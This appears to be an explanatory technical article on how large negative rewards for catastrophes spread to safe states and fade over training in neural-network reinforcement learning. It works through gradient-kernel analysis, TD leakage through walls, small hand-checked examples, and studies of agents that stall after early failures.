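# How catastrophe penalties spread to safe states, and how they fade, in reinforcement learning with neural networks

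## How a penalty at one state changes the value of others

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions work best. It acts in an environment, such as a video game or a robot's surroundings, and after each action it receives a number called the reward. To teach the agent to avoid a catastrophe, such as a robot hitting a person or a car leaving the road, designers give a large negative reward and often end the trial. When the agent uses a neural network to estimate future reward, this penalty also lowers its estimates for other situations, some of them harmless. The agent may then avoid places it needs to visit and stop exploring. Later training on harmless situations also weakens the penalty's effect, and the agent returns to the danger. Both effects occur because each training step changes weights that the network uses for many situations.

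### States, values and targets

A state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as a square on a grid or the image on a screen. In each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, collects a reward and arrives in the next state. An episode is a run of steps from a start to an end, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is often close to 1.

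The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under some policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. An ε-greedy agent does too, except that with a small probability ε it picks a random action, so it sometimes tries actions with low estimates.

The agent has to estimate these values from experience. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this one step at a time. After a step from s with reward r, it computes the TD error

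δ = r + γ·V(next state) − V(s)

and moves V(s) by a fraction α of this error, where α is the step size. The sum r + γ·V(next state) is the target. Since the target itself contains an estimate, the method has the name bootstrapping. If the step ends the episode, the target is r alone. A penalty therefore moves backwards through the estimates. The value one step before the catastrophe falls first, and values further back follow on later visits, once their own targets have dropped. Q-learning works in the same way on Q-values and assumes the best next action in its target.

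A deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. It usually trains on small random batches from a replay buffer, which stores past steps. The network can train on a single catastrophe many times, as long as that step stays in the buffer.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) defines catastrophe states as those known in advance to be visited rarely or never by an optimal policy. Danger states are those from which a catastrophe is only a few steps away. They can be distinguished from other states because physical environments are sparsely connected; if any state could follow any other, every state would be dangerous.

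### What one update does elsewhere

A table holds one entry per state, and an update at s changes only the entry for s. A table does not work for camera images because almost every image the agent sees is new. With function approximation, the agent instead computes V(s) from a set of shared weights θ, so experience with one state carries over to states it has never seen. This is why agents use networks, but it also means that a penalty at one state can lower the values of safe states.

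Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive the size of this effect for Q-values; the steps are the same for V. Let ∇V(s) be the gradient of V at s, the list of numbers that give, for each weight, how fast V(s) rises as that weight rises. The training step sets the weights to

θ_new = θ + α·δ·∇V(s).

For any other state s′, a Taylor expansion gives the change in value to first order:

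V_new(s′) − V(s′) ≈ ∇V(s′)·(θ_new − θ).

Inserting the change in the weights yields

change at s′ ≈ α·δ·[∇V(s)·∇V(s′)].

The bracket is an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large and positive when the same weights raise both values. It is called the neural tangent kernel, and *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) uses it to measure interference between two states.

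In a table, every state has its own weight. The gradient at s is 1 for the weight of s and 0 for all others, so the inner product for two different states is 0 and updating one doesn't change the value of the other. In a linear model, V(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) is a fixed list of features that describe the state. The gradient is φ(s), and the formula is exact. For a neural network, the formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the weight change. Where ordinary rewards are around 1, a penalty of −100 can produce an error about a hundred times the usual size, so the true side effects of the first penalty updates may differ a good deal from the formula's result.

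For all state-action pairs together, Achiam and colleagues write the average update as

Q_new ≈ Q + α·K·D·(target − Q),

where K is the matrix of all gradient products and D holds, on its diagonal, the share of the training data that each pair supplies. The off-diagonal entries of K carry every side effect. A pair with no share in the data contributes no error of its own, yet the errors of other pairs still move its value.

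For a fixed K and a small enough step size, Achiam and colleagues derive a condition that guarantees every update brings the estimates closer to the optimal ones. With equal data everywhere and γ = 0.99, the off-diagonal entries in a row of K may add up to at most 1/199 of the diagonal entry, which rules out nearly all generalisation. They call the condition extremely restrictive and concede that it may not explain why linear methods so often succeed. Still, it suggests that the more strongly an approximator generalises, the less likely it is to learn stably. Consistent with this, experiments in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the paper's own measure of interference correlated with unstable performance across several network architectures.

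Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient product describes how an update at one state changes the value of another, not how close the two values are. Two screens that differ by a few pixels can have nearly parallel gradients even if the player dies on one and walks on safely from the other.

Training can reduce how much an update at one state changes the values of others. Lyle and colleagues took one training step on a single transition, recorded how the values at other states changed, and repeated this for many transitions. In a table, which stores each state's value separately, such a step changes only the value of the state it trains on. DQN agents on Atari video games began with updates that spread widely, but after about 5 million frames in games with frequent rewards, their updates resembled those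 of a table. The updates of agents trained without any reward continued to spread widely. Bengio and colleagues also report limited spread. On three Atari games, a Q-learning update changed the loss at neighbouring states by less than a tenth as much as training on the fixed values of a finished agent did.

Neither group studied catastrophe penalties. If their results apply here, penalties should spread furthest early in training, when the agent is unskilled and likely to meet most of its catastrophes.

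### Justified falls and spillover

A low value estimate near a catastrophe can be correct. Suppose a robot crossing a ledge earns +1 if it arrives but has a 10% chance of slipping, which carries a penalty of −100. The correct estimate is the expected return of the crossing, 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−100) = −9.1. Bootstrapping spreads such decreases in value along real transitions, from a state to the states that lead to it, whether the values are stored in a table or estimated by a network.

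The cliff-walking gridworld, a standard teaching example, shows how much caution a penalty at one state can cause at others. The agent crosses a grid beside a row of cliff squares. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. One time in ten, the agent picks a random action. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge, so the agent's random moves sometimes make it fall. Sarsa, a variant whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer path away from the cliff. Both algorithms store their values in a table, so the penalty doesn't spread through similarity between squares. Sarsa's detour is correct for an agent that keeps making random moves but unnecessary for one that stops, so whether the lower values near the cliff are justified depends on which policy the agent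 is evaluating.

Penalty spillover is the part of a drop in a state's estimated value that the real risk of reaching the catastrophe doesn't explain. It depends on the inner product of the network's gradients at the two states, regardless of whether the agent can get from one to the other. If the estimate for the ledge is −40, then 10.1 points of its 41-point drop from +1 are justified and the other 30.9 are spillover. An agent that turns back at the ledge behaves the same way whether its low estimate comes from real risk or from spillover. Separating the two parts requires the true risk, which can be calculated exactly or estimated from many simulated runs. Another option is to compare the network with a tabular learner trained on the same experience, which stores each state's value separately and so has no spillover.

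Spillover can also spread through bootstrapping, because a safe state's falsely low value enters the targets of the states before it. Achiam and colleagues describe this for state-action pairs with little or no data, where generalisation alone sets the value and bootstrapping passes the error on. In Q-learning, the maximum in the target gives some protection against false lows, because an underrated action doesn't affect the maximum as long as another action in the same state has a higher estimate. This protection fails if the penalty has lowered the estimates of all the actions in that state, which is a real possibility when they share most of their weights.

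### An edge cell and a path cell

An example with two weights shows both excessive fear and fading, and is small enough to check by hand. An edge cell E has features (1, 0) and target −100. A safe cell P on the path has features (0.8, 0.6) and target +1. The targets are fixed, so there is no bootstrapping. P also never leads to E, so any fall in P's value is spillover. The weights start at zero and the step size is 0.5. The inner product of the two feature vectors is 0.8, and the inner product of each vector with itself is 1.

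The agent steps on E once. The error is −100, and the update changes the weights to (−50, 0). The estimated value of E is now −50, and that of P is 0.8·(−50) = −40, although the agent has never visited P.

| Stage of training | Weights | Value of E (target −100) | Value of P (target +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| One update at E | (−50, 0) | −50 | −40 |
| Then six updates at P | (−17.7, 24.2) | −17.7 | +0.36 |
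| Then P until it is right | (−17.2, 24.6) | −17.2 | +1 |
| Exact solution | (−100, 135) | −100 | +1 |

Suppose that the agent can also stand still, which is worth 0. Each visit to P would halve the error there, taking its value from −40 to −19.5, then −9.25, and above 0 on the sixth visit. A greedy agent never visits P, because −40 is less than 0 and standing still produces no data about P. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and only these two actions would visit P in one decision out of twenty, so six visits would take about 120 decisions on average. Increasing the penalty from −100 to −1,000 would raise the number of visits needed only from six to nine. The error persists because the agent avoids P, a trap that also appears in experiments on uncorrected fear.

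If something other than the agent's own estimates, such as a fixed route or a human operator, repeatedly sends it over P until the value there is correct, the value at E rises from −50 to −17.2. The agent loses about two thirds of what it had learned about the penalty without going near the edge.

Bengio and colleagues give a general rule that explains both failures. An update at one state improves the estimate at another if the product of the two TD errors and the gradient product is positive, and worsens it if that product is negative. Nearby states tend to have a positive gradient product, so training on one usually improves the other when both estimates are too high or both are too low. At the start, E has an error of −100 and P an error of +1, so training on either cell makes the other one worse. Such pairs probably occur wherever safe states border catastrophic ones.

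### Forgetting, and the order of the data

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of what a network has learned about some inputs as it trains on others. The fading of a penalty is one example. The word "catastrophic" refers to the severity of the loss, not to catastrophe states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) uses the more neutral term "churn" for any change in a network's output at inputs outside the current training batch. The same gradient kernel and TD errors determine churn.

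Networks are especially likely to forget penalties because an agent that successfully avoids a catastrophe stops generating data about it. Lipton and colleagues consider how this happens under different ways of sampling experience. If the network trains on each step as it comes, the catastrophe disappears from the training data immediately. If it trains from a buffer of recent steps, old catastrophes eventually drop out. Even if it samples evenly from all past experience, the share of states that the agent now avoids shrinks towards zero. A large negative reward does not solve the problem for a typical DQN, since it affects training only while the catastrophe is still in the buffer. In a table, by contrast, the value of an avoided state stays unchanged.

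With one safe cell, the penalty at E stops fading when E's value reaches −17.2, which is still low enough to keep a greedy agent off the edge. With more safe cells, it fades further. Suppose each safe cell has 0.8 of the edge feature and 0.6 of a feature that no other cell has. One update at E then puts all the safe cells at −40. Training on them until their values are correct raises E to −10 if there are two of them, and above 0 if there are 23. With 115, E ends above +1, the correct value of the safe cells, so a greedy agent would prefer the edge to any of them.

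The network here has enough capacity to fit the correct values. The weights (−100, 135) satisfy E and P exactly, and a weight of 135 on each private feature does the same for any number of safe cells. The problem comes from the order and amount of the data, unlike cases where a network cannot fit a sharp jump in value. The order and amount of the data matter for large models too. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) analyses networks of infinite width, whose gradient products stay constant throughout training, and finds that the choice and order of the batches still change the final values.

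Keeping the catastrophe in the buffer prevents the fading but slows P's recovery. If the algorithm alternates one update at E with one at P, both values approach their targets, but each update at E pulls P down again. P does not end a round above 0 until the 27th, when E is at about −98. Without the repeated updates at E, P rose above 0 after six updates.

PreQN, an algorithm by Achiam and colleagues, corrects for the gradient product directly. It multiplies the errors in each batch by the inverse of the matrix of gradient products, which to first order cancels the side effects within that batch. In the example, a batch with both cells would move E to −50 and P to +0.5 in one step. The method takes a lot of computation, and it corrects only the states in the batch. The penalty still spreads to a safe cell that the agent has never visited, because that cell is never in a batch.

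## Values that leak through a wall in temporal-difference learning

The example of the edge and the path left out bootstrapping, which carries a wrong estimate back to earlier states. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) call this leakage propagation in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*. Their experiments have positive rewards and no catastrophes. They could simulate the true value of every state, so they could measure the error in each estimate.

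### Two rooms and a wall

The agent moves through a flat area of 400 by 300 units in steps of 20 and cannot cross walls. Circular zones give a reward of +30. The network receives only the agent's two coordinates. One map has two separate rooms, with a reward zone only in the lower room. Another is a corridor folded into an S, with two reward zones and a middle stretch where the true values are close to zero. On both maps, two points on opposite sides of a wall can have almost the same coordinates but very different values.

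The agent moves at random throughout, and the task is to estimate the value function of this policy from 100 trajectories of up to 2,000 steps, which start all over the map. Penedones and colleagues trained the same small network on these data in two ways. TD learning used its usual bootstrapped target, with γ = 0.99. Monte Carlo regression used the return that the agent collected after each state, so its target contained no estimates. For the ground truth, they averaged the returns of 1,000 more trajectories simulated from each point of a grid.

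Both methods made errors at the walls, where a smooth function of the coordinates fits abrupt changes in value poorly. The Monte Carlo errors stayed in a narrow band beside the wall, while the TD errors spread far into the room behind it. That room has no reward and no exit, so its true value is zero everywhere, yet TD gave it positive values. In the S-shaped corridor, TD overestimated the middle stretch because value leaked in through both walls.

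TD also underestimated values in the room with the reward, which Penedones and colleagues describe as a possible "negative" leakage from the empty room. Low values on one side of the wall seem to have lowered the estimates on the other, which is the closest their study comes to a penalty.

Avoidance of one room cannot explain the errors, because the agent's policy was fixed and the data covered both rooms. Real risk or opportunity in the other room cannot explain them either, because no path connects the two. The error began with the network's poor fit at the wall, and the comparison with Monte Carlo regression indicates that bootstrapping spread it.

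### How far the error travels

To show that TD must spread such an error, Penedones and colleagues reduce the room to a line of states 0, 1, 2 and so on, with the wall at state 0. From any state above 0, the agent moves up by one with probability p and down by one with probability q = 1 − p. Because p is below 0.5, it tends to drift towards the wall. All rewards are 0, so all true values are 0. They represent the network's poor fit by assuming that the estimate at state 0 stays at a wrong value c, which training cannot change. Every other state has its own adjustable value, as in a table.

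The average TD update at a state s above 0, with step size α, is

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[γ·p·V(s+1) + γ·q·V(s−1) − V(s)].

Learning comes to rest when the bracket is zero, which means

V(s) = γ·p·V(s+1) + γ·q·V(s−1).

To solve this recurrence, insert V(s) = c·r^s and divide by c·r^(s−1). The result is a quadratic equation for r:

γ·p·r² − r + γ·q = 0.

Its smaller solution is

r = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ),

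which lies between 0 and 1. The other solution is greater than 1 and would make the values grow without limit along the line. TD cannot reach such values from a bounded starting estimate, because each update averages the old estimate with discounted neighbouring estimates. That leaves V(s) = c·r^s, so the error shrinks by the same factor with every step away from the wall.

The discount factor determines how quickly it shrinks. At γ = 1, the square root is 1 − 2p because 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)², so r = 1. As γ approaches 1, the values along the whole line approach the wrong value c.

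Penedones and colleagues assume that c is positive, but the derivation doesn't depend on its sign. The recurrence is linear and has no constant term, so multiplying a solution by any number gives another solution. A false −100 at the wall therefore produces the mirror image of a false +100. For c = −100 and p = 0.4, the formula gives these values:

| Distance from the wall | γ = 0.9 (r = 0.734) | γ = 0.99 (r = 0.956) | γ = 0.999 (r = 0.995) |
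|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −73 | −96 | −99.5 |
| 5 steps | −21 | −80 | −98 |
| 10 steps | −4.5 | −64 | −95 |
| 20 steps | −0.2 | −40 | −91 |

The true value in every cell of the table is 0. A correct learner would reach the same estimates if state 0 really were worth −100, because each estimate is that penalty discounted over the time the agent takes to reach state 0. The agent drifts towards the wall by 0.2 states per step, so it needs 50 steps on average to reach state 0 from state 10. Discounting over 50 steps leaves about 60% of the penalty at γ = 0.99 and about 0.5% at γ = 0.9. The values in the table are somewhat larger in magnitude because some walks are much shorter than average, and the penalty is discounted less over those walks.

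This kind of error is hard to detect from the training signal. At every state above 0, the average TD error is zero because each estimate is consistent with its neighbours. At state 0, which always leads to state 1, the TD error at γ = 0.99 is only about 5, although the value there is wrong by 100.

Penedones and colleagues also explain the leak with a result by Yann Ollivier (2018) about reversible policies, under which the agent makes each move as often as the opposite move in the long run. For these policies, TD minimises the error in the differences between successive states' values, weighted by γ, plus the error in the values themselves, weighted by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, the differences get 99% of the weight, and lowering all values by the same amount doesn't change them. If the value at the wall is wrong, the first term is smallest when every state has that same wrong value, and the second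 is smallest when every other state has value zero, so TD settles between the two.

The symmetry between rewards and penalties holds only while the policy stays fixed. Suppose the agent can choose its direction on the line and learns by Q-learning, whose target uses the better neighbour. A false +100 at the wall would then spread even further than before, giving state 10 a value of 100·0.99^10, about 90. But a false −100 would not spread at all, because state 1 would take its target from state 2, and all values above state 0 would remain at zero. Leaked penalties are therefore more of a problem for methods that evaluate the agent's current behaviour, such as Sarsa and actor-critic methods, in which a critic network estimates values for the actor network that selects actions. Penalties may still spread under Q-learning in a narrow passage with a wall on both sides, where every action can look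 bad.

### Keeping the two sides apart

Monte Carlo regression stops the error from travelling, but its targets are noisier. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019), a follow-up to the study of the rooms, reports that Monte Carlo limits leakage at sharp boundaries but that its returns can have a large variance. Rare catastrophes increase this variance. In the slippery ledge example, the returns of single crossings have a mean of −9.1 and a standard deviation of about 30. Monte Carlo would train every state on the way to the ledge on such raw returns, whereas TD would train the earlier states on the averaged estimate for the ledge.

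Penedones and colleagues tried to remove the cause of the leak instead. They split the network into an embedding, which maps the coordinates to two new numbers, and a value network that takes those numbers as input. They first designed the embedding by hand to move the corridors of the S-shaped map apart. TD then learned values that changed sharply at the walls, with much less error, but designing the embedding required knowing where the walls were.

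Two embeddings learned from the trajectories alone also reduced the error, though by less. The first came from a classifier trained to predict how many steps separate two states. Points on opposite sides of a wall look alike but are many steps apart, so the classifier has to represent them differently. The second was trained to predict the agent's average future position, which also differs between the two sides. It had to be trained on Monte Carlo targets, because TD would have brought the leak into the embedding. Penedones and colleagues do not claim that either method extends to complex inputs such as images.

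The learned embeddings have a more basic limitation for catastrophes. They separate states that look alike but are far apart in time, whereas a ledge is one step from the fall. Penedones and colleagues deliberately keep successive states close together, even if a large reward lies between them, and rely on the TD error to distinguish the states. Their method might keep a penalty from leaking through a canyon wall, but it would do little to stop the penalty from spreading to the path along the rim.

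### Earlier failures at sharp boundaries

Researchers had seen smooth approximators fail near sharp changes in value long before deep reinforcement learning. Boyan and Moore (1995), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied value iteration, which estimates the cost of reaching a goal from each state. It repeatedly updates each estimate to the cost of one step plus the estimated cost from the best next state. Boyan and Moore replaced the table that stores these estimates with various function approximators, trained on a sample of states.

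One of their tasks was to cross a square with two puddles that are costly to step through. Local weighted regression, which bases each estimate mainly on nearby samples, can fit the correct cost function almost perfectly. But when it had to find that function by value iteration, its estimates diverged, as did a neural network's. In another task, a car without enough speed must first reverse up a hill to gain momentum, so the cost jumps at a certain speed. Local weighted regression succeeded on this task, while the neural network diverged.

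Such a failure can occur even when the final values have no sharp boundary. Without the puddles, the correct cost in the square is a linear function of the coordinates, which a quadratic function can represent exactly. Value iteration with a quadratic approximator still diverged. After a few iterations, the true costs were flat across most of the square and dropped near the goal. The quadratic fitted to this shape was too low in the opposite corner, so stepping away from the goal appeared to have a low cost. The next iteration used these underestimates in its targets, and the error grew until the agent's policy was the reverse of the correct one. As in the line of states with Q-learning, choosing the best neighbour spread a falsely good estimate.

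To remedy this, Boyan and Moore replaced the bootstrapped targets with simulated runs to the goal, and trained only on states whose cost such a run had confirmed. This gave near-optimal policies in all their tasks. On the hill, the method left out 50 states near the jump in cost because they never received a confirmed value.

Sutton (1995), in a reply also titled *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reported success on all the same tasks with bootstrapping. He used sparse coarse coding, in which each state activates a few of many local features, so an update mostly affects nearby states. His agents also learned online, from the states they visited, whereas Boyan and Moore's had learned offline. Because he made both changes at once, it's unclear how much each contributed, though earlier results with local weighted regression had shown that a local approximator alone doesn't guarantee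 success. Sutton also found that learning from actual outcomes always gave substantially poorer results, which seems to contradict the advantage of Monte Carlo in the rooms. But the tasks were different. Sutton's agents had to improve their behaviour as they learned, and noisy targets may do more harm in that setting than when evaluating a fixed policy.

A neural network can also learn sharp boundaries accurately. *DeeP-Mod* (2025) compares the values of a DQN with exact ones on Frozen Lake, a small grid of ice with several holes. The exact value is about −3.4 at the lowest holes and between about 5 and 8 in safe cells. The DQN's estimates for the nine safe cells listed are all within 0.4 of the exact values. It even slightly overestimates the cell between two holes, giving 7.44 instead of 7.29. This is an easy case, since the world has few states and the drop at the holes is modest. The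 exact values are also consistent with a discount factor of 0.9, at which errors fade within a few steps.

### Interference in larger networks

In measurements on larger networks, TD reduced interference, although the rooms suggest that it should spread penalties widely. Bengio and colleagues, whose Atari agents passed little of each update on to neighbouring states, tested the effect of bootstrapping with TD(λ), which uses bootstrapped targets at λ = 0, full returns at λ = 1, and a mix of the two in between. On Ms. Pac-Man, the gradients at neighbouring states pointed in more similar directions as λ approached 1, so bootstrapping seems to make networks treat neighbouring states more separately. Another experiment suggests that this separation comes from memorising. In agents that learned to uncover and classify images, lower interference went with a larger gap between performance on training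 images and on new ones, given enough training data.

The line of states shows how bootstrapping can reduce interference and still spread errors. All states above 0 have separate values there, so they don't interfere with each other, but the wrong value still reaches every one of them through the targets. Low interference makes it harder for a penalty to cross a wall, but once the penalty has crossed, bootstrapping can still carry the error onward.

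Small average effects on neighbouring states can also hide large individual ones. On Atari, Bengio and colleagues measured the average change in the loss, the squared TD error, and not the change in the values. Near a catastrophe, an update could plausibly reduce the loss at some neighbours and increase it at others, so the average could be close to zero while the values move a lot.

Bengio and colleagues examined how much the sign of the TD error varied among states within five steps of each other. On Ms. Pac-Man, networks with both large gradient products and strongly varying signs earned much less reward than others. The two properties had a correlation of 0.71. A much smaller learning rate reduced the harm, but training then took many more updates.

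Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, compares value-based learning with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. She uses a measure called the update rank, which builds on the single-step test from the Atari study by Lyle and colleagues. It is roughly the number of independent patterns in the changes that single update steps cause. A table has the highest possible rank, and a network with a single weight, which changes all states together, has rank one. A high rank therefore indicates weak interference.

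Lyle measured the update rank on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, using two actor-critic algorithms. In one, DAAC, the actor and the critic have separate networks, so the critic learns by TD alone. Early in training, this critic had a markedly higher rank than the other networks in every game, and in many games its rank stayed the highest throughout. The actors started with the lowest ranks, and any that overtook the critic did so later. So TD was associated with weaker interference than policy gradients, at least early in training. The comparison is imperfect because Lyle measured changes in the policy for actors and changes in the values for critics. The rank also doesn't measure the size of any particular change, so a critic with a high rank could still lower the value of one safe state by 40 points after a penalty.

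Lyle's explanation is that TD learns sharp differences between states before it learns the overall level. For a table and a fixed policy, she splits the error in the values into patterns, each with a number λ (unrelated to the one in TD(λ)) that describes how the pattern changes from one state to the next. A constant pattern has λ = 1, and a pattern that flips its sign at every step has λ = −1. Under TD, the error in a pattern after training time t is proportional to

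exp(−t·(1 − γλ)).

At γ = 0.99, TD learning reduces the constant pattern at a rate 1 − γλ of 0.01 and the alternating pattern at a rate of 1.99. Monte Carlo learning reduces both at a rate of 1. Early TD targets contain many sharp differences, so a network that fits them learns to treat similar states separately.

The same formula implies that TD removes a nearly constant error about 200 times more slowly than an alternating error of the same size. The first catastrophes produce a nearly constant error if they lower the values of all states by a similar amount, which is likely in a network that begins with strong interference. Their spillover could therefore last well after the interference weakens.

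How often a task gives rewards also matters. On Atari, Lyle and colleagues compared frequent rewards with none at all. A task in which an occasional −100 is almost the only signal lies between these cases. The penalty gives the network a sharp target, but little else trains it to tell safe states apart, so spillover may stay strong for longer than in a game that gives points every few seconds. None of these experiments included a task with such sparse penalties and almost no other reward.

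Interference measured at one moment may not predict later damage well. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) gave a language model one reinforcement-learning update on mathematics prompts, then one on chat prompts, and measured how much the chat update worsened the model's predictions on separate mathematics problems. Across 32 runs from the same starting weights, with different prompts and responses, two diagnostics computed at a single set of weights had correlations of only −0.19 and −0.22 with this damage. Another measure reached 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.69. The experiment concerned text predictions, not estimated values, but it is a reason for caution about forecasting a penalty's spread from one set of gradients.

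A more direct approach is to test the trained agent's behaviour. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures interference by changing one part of a policy's input and recording how much the actions change. To find the true difference in value between two routes, the experimenters force the agent's first choice, let it continue as usual and compare the discounted returns. This comparison doesn't use the critic's estimates, so errors in them cannot distort it. A similar test could reveal spillover in an agent that avoids a safe state. Experimenters would start many simulated runs in that state, let the agent act as usual and compare its average return with the value it had estimated.

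## Island Navigation and a robot hand: agents that stop moving after early failures

In the two rooms, the agent moved at random, so errors in its estimates did not affect where it went. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, studied agents that act on what they have learned and are penalized for failure. On a small island, one agent stepped back and forth between a few dry cells and did not reliably reach its goal. A simulated robot hand trained under a strict limit on failures did not move. Mani and colleagues attribute both results to failures early in training, which they think make the agent keep overestimating risk.

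### Four islands

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Island Navigation task to study whether an agent can avoid failures while it is still learning. A robot walks across a small grid towards a goal. If it enters a water cell, it breaks and the episode ends. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

An agent that always sees the same island can memorise a sequence of moves. Mani and colleagues therefore made four layouts with different starts, goals and water cells, and drew one at random for each episode. The agent received an image of the whole grid, and got a negative reward for entering the water and a positive reward only at the goal.

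One DQN received only the image, while another also received the distance to the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical moves. Both explored the island at first. The DQN without the distance then gave uniformly low Q-values to all states and soon kept to two or three cells near the start, moving between them until the step limit. It had no action for standing still, so moving back and forth was the closest it could get to staying put. The DQN with the distance gave low Q-values to cells next to the water and high ones to cells three moves from it. It explored more of the island and learned an optimal policy.

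Mani and colleagues also trained two DQN variants that represent uncertainty. C51 learns the probability distribution of the return instead of only its mean, so it can distinguish a cell with a small chance of disaster from one that is always mediocre. BootstrapDQN trains several value estimates on different samples of the experience and uses their disagreement to guide exploration. Either feature might reduce excessive caution, but Mani and colleagues discuss only the ordinary DQN's behaviour, so it's unclear from their analysis whether the variants avoided the problem.

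### Spillover or a missing goal

Mani and colleagues interpret the low Q-values as an overestimate of risk. Whether this is right depends on how low the values are. Moves on the island are deterministic and ordinary steps appear to give no reward, so an agent on dry land can walk back and forth for the rest of the episode and collect 0. The correct Q-value of a safe move is therefore at least 0, and any estimate below that is spillover.

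Estimates close to 0 would instead come from the agent never having reached the goal. Suppose the goal gives +50, as in the original task, and γ = 0.99. A cell ten steps from the goal is then worth about 45, but the agent has no data to learn this from, so it would estimate a value near 0 even if the water carried no penalty. Mani and colleagues do not separate this error from spillover.

Testing a tabular learner could show whether the agent stalls because of the network's shared weights or because of poor exploration and too little data. Grids in the original suite have at most 100 cells, so a table for four layouts of that size would need at most 1,600 entries, one for each action in each cell of each layout. If all entries started at 0, the values of moves into the water would become negative, while those of safe moves would stay at 0 until the agent reached the goal. An agent that broke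 ties at random would keep wandering over dry land and eventually reach the goal. If the tabular agent succeeded where the DQN stalled, the shared weights would be the likely cause. If it also stalled, the cause would be exploration and the lack of data. Mani and colleagues did not run this control.

Giving the DQN the distance to water does not isolate the cause either. The extra input makes risky and safe cells easier to tell apart, which should reduce spillover. It also lets the agent apply what it learns about the water on one island to the other three. The agent then fails less often and sees more of each island, so it collects better data. A useful test would be to train a DQN without the distance on the steps the successful agent collected. If this DQN learned good values from them, the original agent's main problem was its data.

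Earlier results suggest that neural networks do not always stall on this task. Leike and colleagues trained two agents on the original layout: Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, and A2C, an actor-critic method. Both solved it, although they entered the water more than 100 times. The task supplied the distance to the water, but the algorithms had no way to treat it as a safety constraint and did not use it.

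Leike and colleagues gave their agents an easier task in several respects. There was only one layout, and each step subtracted one point, so walking back and forth for 100 steps lost 100 points. Rainbow also began with entirely random moves and reduced their share to 1% over 900,000 steps, so it had a long time to correct estimates that were too low. The researchers removed the worst quarter of their runs before averaging, so their averages could exclude a few runs that stalled.

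### Primacy bias and resets

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) introduced the explanation that Mani and colleagues adopt. It defines primacy bias as overfitting to early experience that harms the rest of learning. To provoke this, Nikishin and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. The agent still had not recovered after nearly a million further steps of normal training.

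In another experiment, an agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly, but a fresh agent with the same design learned quickly from the first agent's replay buffer and approached the best possible performance. The data had been good enough, but the first agent's network could no longer learn from them. A similar failure occurred in a task where the agent must swing up a pole and gets a reward only when it succeeds. One agent reached the goal in about 2% of its episodes and still made no progress.

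The stalled agent on the island seems to have a different problem. It soon stops visiting most of the island, so its buffer fills with steps between the same few cells. Even a perfect learner could not work out the value of a path missing from its data. The agent is stuck for the same reason as the one that avoided the path cell P in the two-weight example, and this can happen even if its network has lost no ability to learn.

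Nikishin and colleagues propose a remedy that helps distinguish these explanations. They periodically reset the last layers of the network, or all of it, to new random weights, but keep the replay buffer. On a set of simulated robot tasks, this raised the typical score of one algorithm from 501 to 656. Performance drops after each reset, but in many tasks it recovers within a few thousand steps because the network can relearn from the stored data.

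Mani and colleagues tried resets on a DQN and found significantly more failures during training and no significant improvement in performance. They present this as a reason not to use resets where failures are dangerous. The lack of improvement is also evidence against their own explanation. If the agent had enough useful data and only its old weights kept it from learning, a fresh network should have done better, as it did for Nikishin and colleagues. The result suggests that useful data were missing, at least if Mani and colleagues also kept the buffer.

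The additional failures occur because a reset removes the low values for entering the water along with the mistaken ones for dry land, so the agent has to learn both again. Nikishin and colleagues accept a temporary loss of reward in exchange for better learning later, but even a short relapse can be unacceptable when each failure destroys a robot.

*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of networks that lose their ability to learn, reports that work on primacy bias since 2022 has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation. Researchers now look for causes they can measure, such as units that no longer respond to any input, growing weights, or internal features that become too similar to each other. Measuring these in the stalled DQN would show whether its network had been damaged, which low Q-values alone can't establish.

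### A hand that holds still

In the second case, a limit on expected cost replaces the penalty. A simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to turn a pen to a given orientation, and the reward rises as the pen gets closer to it. Dropping the pen incurs a cost of 1 and is irreversible, so an episode's total cost can't exceed 1, and the expected cost is roughly the share of episodes in which the hand drops the pen.

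Mani and colleagues trained the hand with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced. CPO changes the policy in small steps to maximize expected return while keeping expected cost within a limit. As Mani and colleagues lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also learned less of the task. At a limit of 0.01, which allows about one drop in 100 episodes, the hand learned nothing about turning the pen and did not move.

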